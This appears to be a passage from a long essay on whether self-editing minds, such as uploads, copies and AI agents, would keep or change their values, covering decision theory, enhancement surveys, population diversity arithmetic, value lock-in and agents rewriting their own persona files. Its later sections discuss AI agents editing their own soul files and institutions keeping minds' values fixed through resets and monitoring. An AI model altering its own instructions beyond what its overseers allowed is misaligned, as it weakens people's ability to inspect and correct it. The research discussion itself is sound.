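In one of Pettigrew's examples, Aneri can become a police officer or a conservation officer. She rates conservation at 5, and that would not change. She rates police work at 3, but the job would change her values until she rated it at 10. If she ignores her past selves, she should join the police when she gives her later self a weight above 2/7.

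Each possible outcome includes the values the person would then have, so someone who doesn't know how they will feel can assign probabilities to several answers. This is a partial reply to Paul. The founder may never have been rigid but can still guess how rigid people rate their lives.

Suppose staying flexible counts as 0, the founder again rates permanent rigidity at −1,000, and the rigid mind would rate its own life at 100. Under Pettigrew's rule, the founder should become permanently rigid only if the rigid selves have a combined weight above 1,000/1,100, or about 91%. He thinks people should usually give less weight to selves whose values are far from their own, so most founders would refuse.

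The result is less secure for a mind that expects to live a very long time. If the present self counts for as much as 100 future selves, then 500 future selves have 83% of the weight and 2,000 have 95%. The founder would have to accept a change they now consider a catastrophe, simply because the rigid mind would last so long. Pettigrew also allows giving less weight to selves that are further away in time, which can prevent this. If each future self counts for 1% less than the one before, all of them together never outweigh the present self.

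The rule does not support the argument that a mind should become rigid because it will be glad it did. Pettigrew argues that "I'll be glad I did it" is always bad reasoning, because it judges both what happened and what might have happened by the standards of only one future self. The rigid mind would be glad it became rigid, but a founder who had stayed flexible might be just as glad of that. In a later paper on nudges, which steer people's choices, Pettigrew takes up a similar worry from Paul and Cass Sunstein that people may approve of a nudge afterwards only because it changed their values.

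The altered mind could use the same rule when the alarm goes off. It would then be the present self, so its dislike of change would count for a lot. But Pettigrew argues that past selves can have some weight too, especially if the present self benefits from their sacrifices. The altered mind exists because a founder gave up their own life for a while, expecting to get it back. If it recognised an obligation to the founder, it might let the keeper restore them despite disliking the idea. A founder planning such a trip could leave that sense of obligation in place when they edit everything else.

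## What people choose when they can change themselves

The two LessWrong commenters each predicted what copies would do from what they could imagine doing themselves. Psychologists and economists have asked larger groups of people related questions, though nobody they asked could really edit a mind. Most people seem willing to change something about themselves but are more reluctant to change some parts than others.

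### Pills for memory and pills for kindness

In *Preferences for Enhancement Pharmaceuticals*, Riis, Simmons and Goodwin (2008) ran four studies on whether young, healthy people would take drugs to improve their social, emotional and cognitive traits. Participants were much more reluctant to improve traits they thought fundamental to who they were, such as being at ease in company, than less fundamental ones such as concentration.

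Mind Hacks' *Fearing pharmaceutical modifications* (2008) lists the 19 traits by how fundamental participants considered them. Reflexes, rote memory and wakefulness ranked lowest, and mood, self-confidence, empathy and kindness ranked highest. When participants explained why they would refuse a pill, they mostly mentioned authenticity.

A wish to remain the same person explains these refusals better than the argument from values, which doesn't predict them. The pills were supposed to make people kinder and more confident, and someone who values kindness has a reason to want more of it.

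There are other explanations, though. The blog Philosophy, et cetera (2009) points out that most people distinguish between improving yourself naturally and doing it artificially, so someone who refuses an empathy pill may still want more empathy. There is some evidence for this distinction. *What drives public attitudes towards moral bioenhancement and why it matters* describes an experiment in which 293 Americans read about a 13-year-old bully who was offered a programme to increase empathy, either a pill or a video game depending on the reader. It reports that people disapproved of the pill but were open to the video game.

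Riis and colleagues offered a drug for every trait, so a general dislike of drugs can't fully explain why people were less willing to improve their kindness than their memory. People might object more to a drug for kindness if they thought kindness was easier to improve without one. Readers of *Improved Cores Unwanted*, an Overcoming Bias blog post about the study, disagreed about whether it is. One thought a sad film could quickly make somebody more empathetic, while another expected that exercises could improve memory but that empathy would need drugs.

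Another reader suspected that people were saving face, because asking for more of an admired trait means admitting you don't have enough of it. One worried that a kindness pill would make them kinder in every encounter, including those where they were already kind enough, but thought it would be great to become better at noticing when kindness was appropriate. This reader might therefore accept an edit more precise than the pill.

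Riis and colleagues also found that advertising slogans affected people's choices. When a slogan presented the pill as enabling the fundamental self instead of enhancing it, people became more interested in changing a fundamental trait and no longer preferred to change less fundamental ones. The slogan could have reassured people who worried about authenticity, but it could also have reassured people who were embarrassed to admit a fault. Either way, if a new slogan can remove people's reluctance to change fundamental traits, that reluctance may not hold back a mind that has centuries to find a flattering description of the change it wants.

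### Refusing at any benefit

The best evidence on how many people refuse outright comes from Immordino, Macis and colleagues (2026), in *Human Enhancement Technologies*. They surveyed 5,556 American adults, using quotas to match the population on characteristics such as age, gender and education. Each person read about one technology, either an implant or a genetic change, with a cosmetic, health or productivity benefit. Some read that it would restore an ability and others that it would enhance one, though the change in ability was the same. The possible side effects were either mild and temporary or severe and long-lasting.

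About 53% said they would adopt the technology. Calling it an enhancement lowered that share by about five percentage points, as much as severe side effects did.

In the health and productivity scenarios, Immordino and colleagues also asked people who declined whether a larger benefit would change their minds. About 28% of everyone in those scenarios said they would refuse however large the benefit. This share was roughly 9 percentage points higher for enhancement than for restoration, but only 3.5 points higher for severe side effects than for mild ones. When explaining their answers, the refusers mentioned moral boundaries, human nature and dependence far more than the adopters, who mostly wrote about usefulness.

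Adoption was lowest for cosmetic benefits, so it must have been above 53% in the other two groups combined. That leaves fewer than a fifth who turned down the benefit they were offered but might have accepted a bigger one.

None of these technologies was meant to change anyone's character or values, so the share of people who would side with the stability commenter could be much higher or lower than 28%. A person might welcome better health but be horrified at the idea of becoming devout, or refuse an implant but gladly spend a year in a monastery.

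Most of the refusers didn't want to stop anybody else, since only about 6% of all respondents favoured a ban. Riis and colleagues similarly found that people's judgments of how morally acceptable an enhancement was strongly predicted whether they wanted it to be legal, but not whether they would take it. So a copy that chose not to change might not object to other copies exploring. A copy that comes to believe nobody should change, the kind that made group exploration so risky in the earlier calculation, may be unusual among refusers.

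### Which changes make a different person

In five online experiments, Strohminger and Nichols (*The essential moral self*, 2014) asked Americans which mental changes most affect whether someone is still the same person. In the first, 148 people read about Jim, who has part of his brain replaced after a car accident. Each read one version of what happened to his mind, then rated their agreement that he was still Jim from 1 (complete agreement) to 7 (complete disagreement).

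| What happened to Jim | Average rating |
|---|---|
| No change | 2.3 |
| Can't recognise objects | 2.7 |
| Lost his memories | 3.7 |
| Lost all his desires | 3.7 |
| Lost his moral conscience | 4.8 |

Losing his conscience was the only change that moved the average past the neutral midpoint of 4, and it didn't move it very far.

In the second experiment, which covered more traits, Strohminger and Nichols asked 209 people to imagine pills that would each permanently remove one trait and leave everything else alone, and to rate from 0% to 100% how much each pill would change a person. In the fifth experiment, 79 people imagined meeting a friend they hadn't seen for 40 years, and rated how much various changes to the friend would alter his true self.

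| Kind of trait | Pill | Old friend |
|---|---|---|
| Moral traits | 60.7% | 62.3% |
| Personality | 51.8% | 45.3% |
| Desires and preferences | 40.4% | 31.1% |
| Memories | 39.2% | 36.1% |
| Basic cognition | Not asked | 38.1% |
| Perception | 37.7% | 29.7% |

Participants gave low scores to many changes that a curious mind might try first. They thought a pill that removed someone's enjoyment of rock music would change that person by 29%, and one that removed a wish to be a doctor by 36%. Losing the ability to recognise celebrities scored 19%, but losing the ability to recognise loved ones scored 69%.

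If identity depends on overall similarity, preserving it gives a parent only a weak reason to refuse the edit described earlier, which removes their concern for their children. Most of these participants would probably have disagreed, since removing empathy scored 64%, more than any of the personality traits. For people who think like this, the arguments from identity and from values are mostly reasons to preserve the same part of the mind.

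But becoming a different person isn't always a reason to refuse a change. Participants thought a pill that stopped someone being a jerk would change that person by 64%, and many people would recommend it to someone they know.

People's answers also varied widely around these averages. The standard deviation was about 30 points for both pills, so some people must have thought the pill would change very little and others that it would change nearly everything. A population of copies starts with one person's opinion, which could be almost anywhere in that range.

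In all five experiments, participants answered questions about somebody else. Strohminger and Nichols suggest that people may judge their own identity differently, because someone who lost all their memories might feel more changed than their friends thought they were. People choosing changes to their own minds may therefore protect their memories more than we would expect from these figures.

### People who already want to change

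According to *Which positive personality traits do people want to change?*, an average of 60% of young adults across many countries currently want to change their personality, and their goals predict how their personalities later change. Most research on these goals is based on students' answers about a few broad traits.

These people aren't necessarily explorers, so their choices may not support the commenter who expected exploration. *What explains personality change intervention effects?* (Krämer, Hopwood and colleagues, 2025) describes programmes that help people move from their current personality towards their ideal one. People choose that ideal according to the values they have now. Someone who feels shy and wants to be outgoing already approves of being outgoing, and will probably want to stay that way if they succeed. A year of deliberate melancholy would count as a failure in such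 a programme, even if the person had always wondered what melancholy was like.

Krämer and colleagues compare two ways to close the gap between how people are and how they would like to be. Through self-improvement, people change their traits. Self-acceptance could close the gap without making them more like their original ideal. A mind that could edit itself might find self-acceptance much easier, since it could lower its standards, just as it could remove its ability to feel bored.

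Changes with present methods are modest. *A systematic review of personality trait change through intervention* (2017) combined 207 studies, most of them of clinical treatment, and found an average change of 0.37 standard deviations over about 24 weeks. If scores follow a bell curve, that would move someone from the middle of the population to above about 64% of it. The changes lasted in later follow-ups. *Personality change through a digital-coaching intervention* adds that therapy mainly reduced neuroticism, a tendency towards anxiety and low mood, and that most of the change came in the first few weeks, after which it levelled off.

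Those patients had mostly gone to therapy for mental health problems, and their personalities changed as a side effect. *Does realizing strengths, insight, and behavioral practice through a psychological intervention* notes that researchers know relatively little about people who set out to change their personality. Someone who has spent weeks trying to become more outgoing might describe themselves as more outgoing without behaving very differently. The review *Volitional Personality Development* calls for trials with a different programme for the comparison group, reports on personality from people who know the participants, and longer follow-up.

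So people who want to change usually move a short way in a direction they already favour. It isn't clear how much of this is because they don't want to go further and how much is because they can't, and better tools would change only what they can do.

### Changing a belief

The stability commenter's main example was an atheist who would never become a theist in order to explore. In the post about the pill study, the economist Robin Hanson similarly suspected that the more important a belief is to someone's identity, the less eager they are to improve it through evidence or analysis. He gave no data for this, and the atheist's case is different because the atheist doesn't think theism would be an improvement.

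Strohminger and Nichols included a few religious traits, and participants thought a pill that removed religious piety would change a person by 52%, with a standard deviation of 33 points. In the experiment with the old friend, becoming spiritual scored 64%, about the same as becoming selfish. If the stability commenter saw conversion as becoming someone else, quite a few people would agree.

But people with different religious beliefs had similar ideas about what makes someone who they are. In the third experiment, 318 people imagined that a man's soul had moved into a new body and rated how likely each of his traits was to move with it. They rated moral traits highest and physical traits lowest, and the order was the same among people who didn't believe in souls. So a person's sense of what matters about them might change less than they expect when they take up a new faith, though comparing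 believers with unbelievers can't show what happens to one person who switches.

None of this shows how many people would deliberately adopt a belief they now think is false, and counting converts wouldn't show it either. Some people leave a church because they followed what they took to be the evidence and stopped believing in God, while others join one to marry and may not change their beliefs at all. A person might also take a psychedelic drug for the experience and come away convinced that the universe is conscious, without having sought that belief. To find people like the LessWrong explorer, researchers would have to ask people what they want before they change, because converts may wrongly remember having wanted their new belief all along.

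### From people to uploads

A faithful upload would start with the attitudes of the person it came from, so the human evidence is a reasonable guide to its first choices. However, people may not do what they say they would in surveys.

This evidence is a poorer guide to later choices, because an upload would have very different options. *Attitudes toward pharmacological cognitive enhancement* (Schelle, Faulmüller and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 40 studies of public attitudes to drugs that improve thinking, and medical safety was one of the most common concerns. An upload with backups and copies would have less to fear from a botched change. Strohminger and Nichols's pills were permanent, and Immordino and colleagues didn't vary whether people could undo the change. Neither survey tested whether people would be more willing to accept a temporary change, which was the condition that mattered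 most to the LessWrong explorer, who agreed to become rigid only with an alarm set. Some people who refused a permanent change might accept one that lasted a week.

Uploaded people might also differ from the public from the start. *Individual differences and motives for the acceptance of cognitive enhancement* describes a study in which people with strong norms about purity and high sensitivity to sexual disgust were more likely to condemn mind uploading. If such people mostly declined to upload, the founders would mostly be everyone else, who may be more relaxed about changing themselves in other ways. But some people would upload because they wanted to go on being themselves for as long as possible.

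The surveys are not much use for minds that didn't start out as human. Strohminger and Nichols think people may tie identity to morality because we need to judge who will make a good friend, colleague or partner, and moral character predicts this better than memory or taste does. A mind that had never depended on anyone's goodwill might not make that connection. It could see its kindness as one more trait to adjust, and be far more attached to its memory for numbers.

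## How individual choices add up across a population of copies

One of the two LessWrong commenters put H/D, the ratio of what humans can reach to what one founder's copies can reach, below 2, and the other put it above 100. They were in effect guessing how many changes every copy of a founder would refuse, and how much of mind-space each refusal closes off.

### How many commitments each estimate allows

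Suppose that each commitment a founder's copies never give up closes off half of the mind-space still open to them. After one commitment they can reach half of H, after two a quarter, and after k independent commitments

H/D = 2ᵏ

The stability commenter's guess about atheism has this form, because on that guess one refusal rules out at least half of the states a human can reach. One such commitment gives a ratio of 2, which is already above the explorer's estimate, and seven give 128, which is enough to reach the stability commenter's. On this assumption, the large gap between the two estimates comes only from a disagreement about whether a founder has about seven such commitments or none.

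The stability commenter also thought that any mind probably has dozens or hundreds of convictions as basic as atheism. Twelve halvings give a ratio of 4,096 and twenty-four give almost 17 million, so given this belief, "above 100" was a very cautious estimate.

But commitments overlap. An atheist who refuses to become a Christian will usually refuse to become a Muslim for the same reason, and refusing to become a former believer closes off nothing that refusing belief hadn't closed off already. Suppose the first commitment still removes half of the space, but each later one removes only a tenth of what is left:

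| Commitments | H/D if each removes half | H/D if later ones remove a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 7 | 128 | 3.8 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 6.4 |
| 24 | 17 million | 23 |
| 36 | 69 billion | 80 |

With this much overlap, it takes about 38 commitments to reach a ratio of 100, so the stability commenter could be right about both the dozens of commitments and the ratio of 100.

The explorer could have firm commitments too. Someone who would never torture anyone or abandon their children might still be willing to try most other things. If six commitments each rule out a tenth of the space that remains, 53% stays open, for a ratio of 1.9. Nobody has measured any of these shares, so the arithmetic only shows what a person has to believe to hold each estimate.

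### More copies or more founders

If a founder has seven independent commitments, their copies can reach 1/128 of the space, or 0.8%. This is true of ten copies and of ten billion, provided that none of them ever breaks a commitment. A second founder with different commitments opens up another 0.8%, minus any overlap. On average, n founders whose commitments are unrelated can together reach

1 − (127/128)ⁿ

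of the space. The founders might also have some commitments in common. If all of them share three of their seven, they are all confined to the same eighth of the space, however many of them there are.

| Founders | Unrelated commitments | Three of seven shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 6 | 5% | 4% |
| 36 | 25% | 11% |
| 100 | 54% | 12% |
| 1,000 | Nearly 100% | 12.5% |

This illustration uses invented numbers, but it suggests that anyone who wants a varied population should worry less about the number of copies than about the number of founders and how they were chosen.

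### Who the founders would be

Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, expected most uploads to be copies of very few people. His example is an uploaded contract lawyer who doesn't care whether there are more people like her. She agrees to be copied if the copy could repay a loan for its own hardware and still earn enough to find life worth living. She keeps agreeing until there are so many contract lawyers that their wages fall to the lowest income she would accept. Most of the other contract lawyers then lose their jobs, and a large share of those who remain are copies of her.

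A few uploads who think like this are enough to change a whole profession. In trades where no upload has any training, copies could borrow money to learn. Hanson adds that if scanning a brain is very expensive, or if computers are cheap enough to run the first uploads very fast, the early ones will gain a lead in experience that later ones can't easily make up. Billions of copies of the first few dozen uploads might then fill almost every kind of job. He later expected that most uploads would be copies of about a thousand people, and called the copies of one person a clan.

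Three dozen founders with unrelated commitments could reach a quarter of the space, and a thousand could reach nearly all of it. But the founders in Hanson's scenario would have a lot in common. As wages fell, the population would increasingly consist of capable people who would work for very little and value life even when it is hard. Investors would speed this up by looking for such people, since they are the most likely to repay a loan. A critic at Econlib (2016), an economics site, asked why uploads wouldn't then mostly be copies of the most "robot-like" humans. If they were, the right-hand column of the table would be the better guide, and going from a hundred founders to a thousand would add almost nothing to the space they could reach.

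Hanson also thinks investors would want people whose values are pliable, which makes the result harder to predict. A pliable founder has fewer commitments, and one with only three could reach an eighth of the space alone. That is as much as a thousand founders could reach together if each had seven commitments and all shared three of them. But an investor wants the founder to adapt to the work, and may not want to pay for a year of faith or melancholy.

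### Coverage and effective diversity

So far, we have counted a region of mind-space as reached if even one mind enters it. Coverage, the share of mind-space that a population has reached in this sense, doesn't show how common each kind of mind is.

Suppose 99% of a population belongs to one type and the other 1% is spread evenly over 100 other types. There are 101 types, but somebody who met two members at random would find that they were the same type about 98% of the time. The inverse Simpson index, which ecologists use for species, turns this chance into a number of types:

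effective diversity = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … )

where each p is the share of the population that belongs to one type. Ten equally common types give 10. The population with 101 types gives 1/(0.99² + 100 × 0.0001²), which is about 1.02, so by this measure it is barely more varied than a population of identical minds.

Coverage can grow much more than effective diversity, even among one founder's copies. Suppose the founder with seven commitments and a million copies has a 1% chance of breaking each commitment in each copy, with all breaks independent. The commitments divide mind-space into 128 equal regions, according to which of them a mind keeps. About 93% of the copies keep all seven and stay in the founder's region, but on average the population occupies about 51 regions. Its coverage is therefore 40%, compared with 0.8% if every copy kept all seven commitments, while its effective diversity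 is only about 1.15.

The stability commenter would point out that nearly every copy in this population is still an atheist with the founder's other convictions, and the explorer would note that H/D has fallen to about 2.5. But the result depends on copies breaking their commitments independently. If one persuasive book converts them all, the whole population moves to a new region and its coverage stays at 0.8%.

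The better measure depends on what the variety is for. If the aim is to find a difficult proof or write an unusual kind of music, coverage is better, because one mind in the right place may be enough. The commenter who feared living among billions of von Neumanns cared about company, which seems to depend on effective diversity. But in a population of a hundred billion, even the unusual 1% is a billion minds, far more than anyone could get to know, so a person who could search for them needn't be lonely. That person would be worse off if the population made decisions by majority vote.

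### Pressure to agree

The stability commenter expected that copies who mostly talk to each other would become set in their shared opinions. Hanson makes a similar prediction in his later book on uploads, according to Reason's review, *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*. He thinks upload society would be much more conformist than today's industrial societies, partly because most of an upload's companions would be copies that differ only slightly from it.

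Conformity can remove unusual opinions quickly. Suppose 100,000 of a million copies hold an unusual view, and in each round every copy asks three others at random and adopts the majority view among them. Each round changes the view's share from x to 3x² − 2x³. The number of copies holding it falls to 28,000 after one round, about 2,300 after two and 16 after three. If each copy instead adopted the view of one other copy chosen at random, the share would stay at about a tenth on average. In this example, minority views disappear more because copies follow the majority than because they listen to each other.

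In 1994 Hanson expected some pressure on copies to diverge. He claimed that identical twins who live together differ more than twins who grow up apart, and that an upload in a family of a million copies should likewise try even harder to be different, including in its values. He gives no source for the claim about twins, and a copy that wants to stand out could take up a hobby without changing its values.

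His chapter *What Will It Be Like To Be an Emulation?* (2014) suggests that uploads would base their identity less on their individual personality and abilities and more on belonging to a particular team, while each clan would show off what its members had in common. A copy could then feel distinctive because of whom it works with, even if its mind remained similar to its founder's.

Hanson expects employers to copy successful teams whole. If a team of six people from six clans were copied a billion times, each member would spend the day with five quite different minds. But the population would still have only six founders, so it could reach about 5% of the space in the earlier illustration. Its members would hardly notice the lack of variety unless they looked for somebody from outside the six clans.

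### Groups that delete their variants

*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) describes copies that cooperate much more closely. It defines a superorganism as a group of related uploads who are willing to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. Shulman expects such groups to be very productive because they can delete members freely.

A group of this kind would save the state of one of its members while that member was rested and alert. Whenever a short task came up, the group would start a copy from the saved state, let it do the task and then delete the copy. Shulman thinks this might multiply output several times for jobs that take less than about an hour. For longer jobs, the group could save a new state after a copy had learned what it needed to know.

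The same method would keep everyone's values alike. The group could exhaustively test a saved mind, using staged situations and direct observation of its software, until the group was confident of that mind's loyalties. Every copy would start with those loyalties and would agree to be shut down before its experiences could change them.

Shulman argues that only a few suitable founders would need to agree to this, and that people's views about survival vary. In a survey of philosophers, more than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives when a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Someone with a view like this might consider deletion no worse than forgetting an evening. Others might see themselves as soldiers who would die for their country, many times over if another copy could carry on their plans.

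It is less obvious that such a group would explore little. Shulman suggests that it could give thousands or millions of copies different kinds of education, or alter their software to imitate the effects of drugs and brain surgery. Most alterations would probably leave a copy impaired or mentally ill. The group would use the best performers as the template for the next generation and delete the others.

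If a superorganism tries a million altered minds in a week and keeps one, its D could be very large, because D includes states that descendants only pass through, but its effective diversity at the end of the week is 1. Keeping only one mind might also make its search worse. The coding agents of Zhang and colleagues did better when the program kept weaker agents as possible parents than when it always branched from the best one. A superorganism could keep its failures in storage for the same purpose, and they would take up no computing time unless they were run.

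Shulman expects superorganisms to dominate any unregulated market, because even a modest advantage would let them outbid other uploads for hardware. Countries that banned them might fall behind those that didn't. He imagines a war in which a first strike destroys the enemy but retaliation kills 90% of the attacker's population. That would be a catastrophe for ordinary people, but a superorganism would experience it much like the deletion and replacement that happen every day. In his 2010 seminar *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, he made the argument about intelligent software in general.

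Hanson disagreed in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a blog post from 2011. He pointed out that values are more unified in a single brain than in a family or a species, and in a firm than in a nation. If sharing values were easy and brought large gains, we would expect to see more of it on large scales. Parts of a large system adapt to local conditions, their values may change as they adapt, and finding and removing the differences could take a lot of work. Minds also don't need the same values to work together. Property rights, contracts and trade already let people with different values cooperate, and an upload could agree to the terms of its life before anyone created it.

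Hanson also thought that a group that keeps returning to one saved mind would innovate less. A copy that spends years on bridges and another that spends years on tax law can't easily merge what they have learned, and a mind that is good at both on average may be much worse at each than a specialist. He therefore expected one worker to be intensely trained for each range of tasks, then copied to do all the work in that range. If he is right, the number of types depends roughly on how finely employers divide the work, though many specialists could still come from one founder and share that founder's values.

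A reader of the post added that the members of a superorganism would have to put its needs above their own lives, but could otherwise be as different as they liked. That one shared commitment would still rule out every state in which a copy cared more about itself than about the superorganism.

### Competition and the value of being rare

In a competitive economy, small advantages compound. Suppose two clans each start with half of a population of one million, and one grows 1% faster per period while the total stays the same. After 500 periods the slower clan has about 6,900 members, and after 1,000 it has about 48. Effective diversity falls from 2 to nearly 1 long before the slower clan disappears. Coverage falls only when the clan's last member is gone. That would happen soon after if wages were too low for less productive uploads to pay for their hardware.

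Hanson expected competition to change what minds want as well as which clans are common. Uploads reluctant to copy themselves would become a smaller share of the population. Those who copied themselves wildly because they liked company would multiply at first, then run out of money. In the long run, the most common values would be those that brought a lineage the best financial return, and spending on "frills" that didn't make anyone more productive would disappear. Adopting a faith for a month out of curiosity would probably count as a frill.

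Competition can also force minds to change. Shulman argues that if an alteration makes workers more productive but carries some risk of insanity or changed values, everyone may have to adopt it because those who refuse will fall below subsistence. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) explores scenarios in which evolution keeps producing complex and intelligent organisation while gradually eliminating forms of being. Shulman warns that happiness, conscious experience and humour could largely vanish. Such a population might end up extremely far from its founders even though no one wanted to explore.

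In a December 2025 talk, the AI researcher Beren Millidge questioned whether competition makes everything alike. Plankton compete fiercely in an ocean that is much the same everywhere, yet there is an enormous variety of species, and no super-plankton has replaced all the others. He explained this by frequency-dependent selection, in which a type's success depends on how common it is. When one species spreads, others gain from specialising against it, and its advantage shrinks. Species with unrelated strategies then do better, so many types persist together.

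Copies of one mind should be especially easy to exploit, because a trick that fools one will probably fool the rest. A rival who had studied how the contract lawyer negotiates could use that knowledge against every copy. Rare minds would be safer because rivals would gain little from studying them.

The LessWrong explorer suggested that variety would become more valuable as it became scarce. Whether this keeps rare types from disappearing depends on how much extra customers pay for them. Suppose one type of mind does 10% more work than another, and customers pay extra for a type in proportion to the share of the population that doesn't belong to it. People copy whichever type earns more until the two earn the same.

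| Premium for a type that is almost absent | Share of the more productive type | Effective diversity |
|---|---|---|
| 10% or less | 100% | 1 |
| 20% | 76% | 1.57 |
| 50% | 62% | 1.89 |

The less productive type survives only if the premium for rarity outweighs its lower productivity. Hanson's paper gives a reason to expect such a premium in trades that need creativity, where large families of copies might do badly because they think too much alike. He expected being common to be an advantage in contract law, because clients could learn what to expect from one copy and expect the same from all the others. A demand for interesting company would help fewer minds if the workers could barely pay for their own hardware.

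Millidge goes further and argues that competition produced many of the values people care about. Kindness, loyalty and a sense of fairness spread because they helped hold groups together, and groups that cooperate beat individuals who fight each other. He thinks a society of many AI systems might develop something similar, but he lists several ways this could fail. One AI could become far more powerful than the rest, or AI systems could read each other's minds so well that they no longer needed trust. Agents might merge instead of trading, or they might calculate well enough when betrayal would benefit them that they needed no general rule against it.

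Several of Millidge's readers objected. One thought his talk underestimated how much copying changes competition, because an AI that gains more computer chips can fill them with copies of itself. This seems a serious problem for the comparison with plankton, since a mind can spread without changing, while a species that spreads into a new habitat usually has to adapt and may split into several species. Others said machines could cooperate without including humans, or without caring about one another. Millidge largely accepted that competition only sometimes produces goodness. His case for continued variety doesn't depend on it doing so, since a world of many ruthless types would still be diverse.

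### Holding values fixed

Biological evolution never stops producing variation because copying is imperfect, but minds that run on computers could avoid copying errors. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that institutions could preserve detailed values and pursue them for millions of years, perhaps trillions, once artificial general intelligence exists (AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person).

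The simplest part of the argument concerns storage. A computer can keep several copies of the same data and go by the majority. If each stored digit has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent, the majority vote of three copies will be wrong about three times in a million, and that of five about once in a hundred million. Each extra copy takes the same amount of storage, but the error rate falls exponentially. Keeping the copies far apart protects the data against fires and earthquakes, which damage many digits at once. The data could include whole minds, so people in the far future could start one up and ask it about a problem its creators never imagined.

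This protects a mind in storage, but not the values of a mind that is awake and learning, because learning changes the mind even when the computer makes no errors. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could handle this by resetting minds to a tested state as often as the work allows. Where a task needs long experience, less experienced versions could watch over the more experienced ones. For an important decision, the institution could wake several fresh copies of the original mind, explain the situation to each in a different order and let them discuss it. If some argument kept changing the copies' values, the institution could stop exposing them to it, or in the extreme case halt philosophy or even technological progress.

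They also propose majority votes among minds with slightly different backgrounds. If each of three copies has an independent 10% chance of having drifted on some question, the chance that most of them have drifted is 2.8%. This is the same calculation as for the copies who each consulted three others, and it has the same drawback. A vote can't distinguish a copy whose values have drifted from one that has understood something the others haven't. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that their methods would suppress not only unwanted changes but also changes that come from reflection, which many people would want to keep. A vote also can't correct drift that affects every copy in the same way, a particular danger among copies of one founder.

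They claim only that lock-in is feasible if a dominant institution wants it, and they think uploads would be awkward to use for this. People want some things for themselves, so two copies of one person could conflict because each wanted its own happiness. Repeatedly resetting a human mind would also raise severe ethical problems.

Locking in values doesn't have to make a population uniform. An institution could preserve a rule that protects rare types, much as a constitution can protect minorities. Shulman imagines a police force made of copies of one carefully tested mind, perhaps one for every other resident, with each officer replaced before its views could change. He points out that this force could enforce either a liberal democracy or a permanent totalitarian state. In the democracy, everyone except the identical police could explore as much as they liked.

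Stable AI could also weaken the competition that removes variety. Hanson's argument assumes that what a mind wants affects how well it works, so a lineage whose wants make it less productive falls behind. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that if anyone can build capable AI systems with any goal, a group that loves opera could employ workers just as good as those employed by a group that loves only money. The opera lovers would still grow more slowly if they spent their income on opera instead of investing it. To keep their place, they would need an agreement that limits how fast the others can grow, and they would have to secure it while they were still numerous enough to bargain.

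## Whether today's AI models hold on to the identity they are given

The arguments so far concern minds that nobody has built, such as uploads and perfectly rational agents. People already copy and edit language models, and can ask them how they would feel about a change.

A language model has at least two identities it could hold on to. Its developer trains it to behave as a particular character, usually a helpful assistant. Whoever uses it can then describe a different character in the system prompt, the instructions the model reads before a conversation starts. A model that abandons the role in its prompt may be returning to its trained character, so the same behaviour can look like change or stability.

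### What an AI agent can change about itself

OpenClaw is a framework for running AI agents, which are language models that use tools and keep working with little supervision. According to *Agents of Chaos* (2026), each OpenClaw agent operates from a folder of text files. SOUL.md sets the agent's persona, tone and limits, IDENTITY.md gives its name and describes it, and MEMORY.md holds its long-term notes. According to *Autoreflection* (2026), the agent rereads its soul and memory files at every "heartbeat", a regular check-in. It can also edit its soul file, write new tools for itself and create other agents.

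Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, divides an agent like this into five layers.

| Layer | What it contains | How easily people can see a change |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Basic abilities and knowledge | Only through behaviour |
| Post-training | The trained character and its refusals | Only through behaviour |
| Self-description | Files such as SOUL.md | Easily |
| Memory | Stored notes and events | They can read it, but may not know its effects |
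| Later changes to the weights | New training based on the agent's own activity | Hardly at all |

Tallam points out that editing an agent's self-description changes its instructions, while editing its weights (the numbers a model learns in training) changes whatever interprets those instructions. People can say they have changed without changing, but an agent that reads its self-description before every action may behave differently as soon as it edits the file.

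OpenClaw agents can edit their self-description and memory. The coding agents of Zhang and colleagues could rewrite the code around their language model but not the model itself. A model that helps its developer train a successor can affect the deeper layers indirectly, though people direct that work. So today's agents are freest to change the layers where people can most easily inspect and undo the changes.

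Some operators don't let agents change their own soul files. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) describes a study of thirteen OpenClaw agents that were all denied this permission to prevent personality drift. Where agents do have permission, it is hard to know how often they use it. Most OpenClaw agents run on private machines, and the evidence comes mainly from what they post in public, so agents that write about changing themselves are probably over-represented.

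### Agents that rewrite their own description

In *MicroVerse*, Ng, Joshi and colleagues (2026) built a simulated desert to measure how agents revise their descriptions of themselves. Claude Haiku 4.5 runs all 25 agents, which live on a grid of 50 by 50 squares. They can move, trade, talk or attack, and an agent that runs out of water dies.

Each agent starts with two copies of a profile that lists its values, moral boundaries, personality and goals. The characters range from deeply helpful to ruthless. One copy never changes, and the agent can rewrite the other only when it "reflects". The agent scores each new memory's importance from 1 to 10 and reflects once the total reaches a threshold. It then sees both copies and some of its most important memories, and decides whether to revise the editable copy.

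Ng and colleagues ran a simulation of 25 agents for 40 steps at each of three thresholds. At a threshold of 40, five agents revised their profiles, on average at about step 19. Two did at a threshold of 80, and one did at 150, for a total of eight revisions in 75 cases.

Many agents never reached the threshold, and many died, so we can't count this as 67 refusals. At the lowest threshold, only 12 of the 25 were still alive at the end. To judge how reluctant the agents were, we would need to know how many reflected and then left their profile unchanged.

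In a longer study, with up to 300 steps per run, agents revising their profiles added 111 moral boundaries across nine runs, 27 of them about self-deception. A ruthless character called Drusa added "I will not use spiritual language to mask the will to power." Another agent, Hale, revised its profile five times without completing a trade, and eventually described itself as capable of self-deception.

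In the three runs that Ng and colleagues report in detail, no group of characters ended with fewer boundaries than it started with. In principle, the extra commitments made these agents slightly harder to change. But the simulation did not make them respect their boundaries, and Ng and colleagues stress that they measured changes in self-description, which may not reflect any change in values or conduct.

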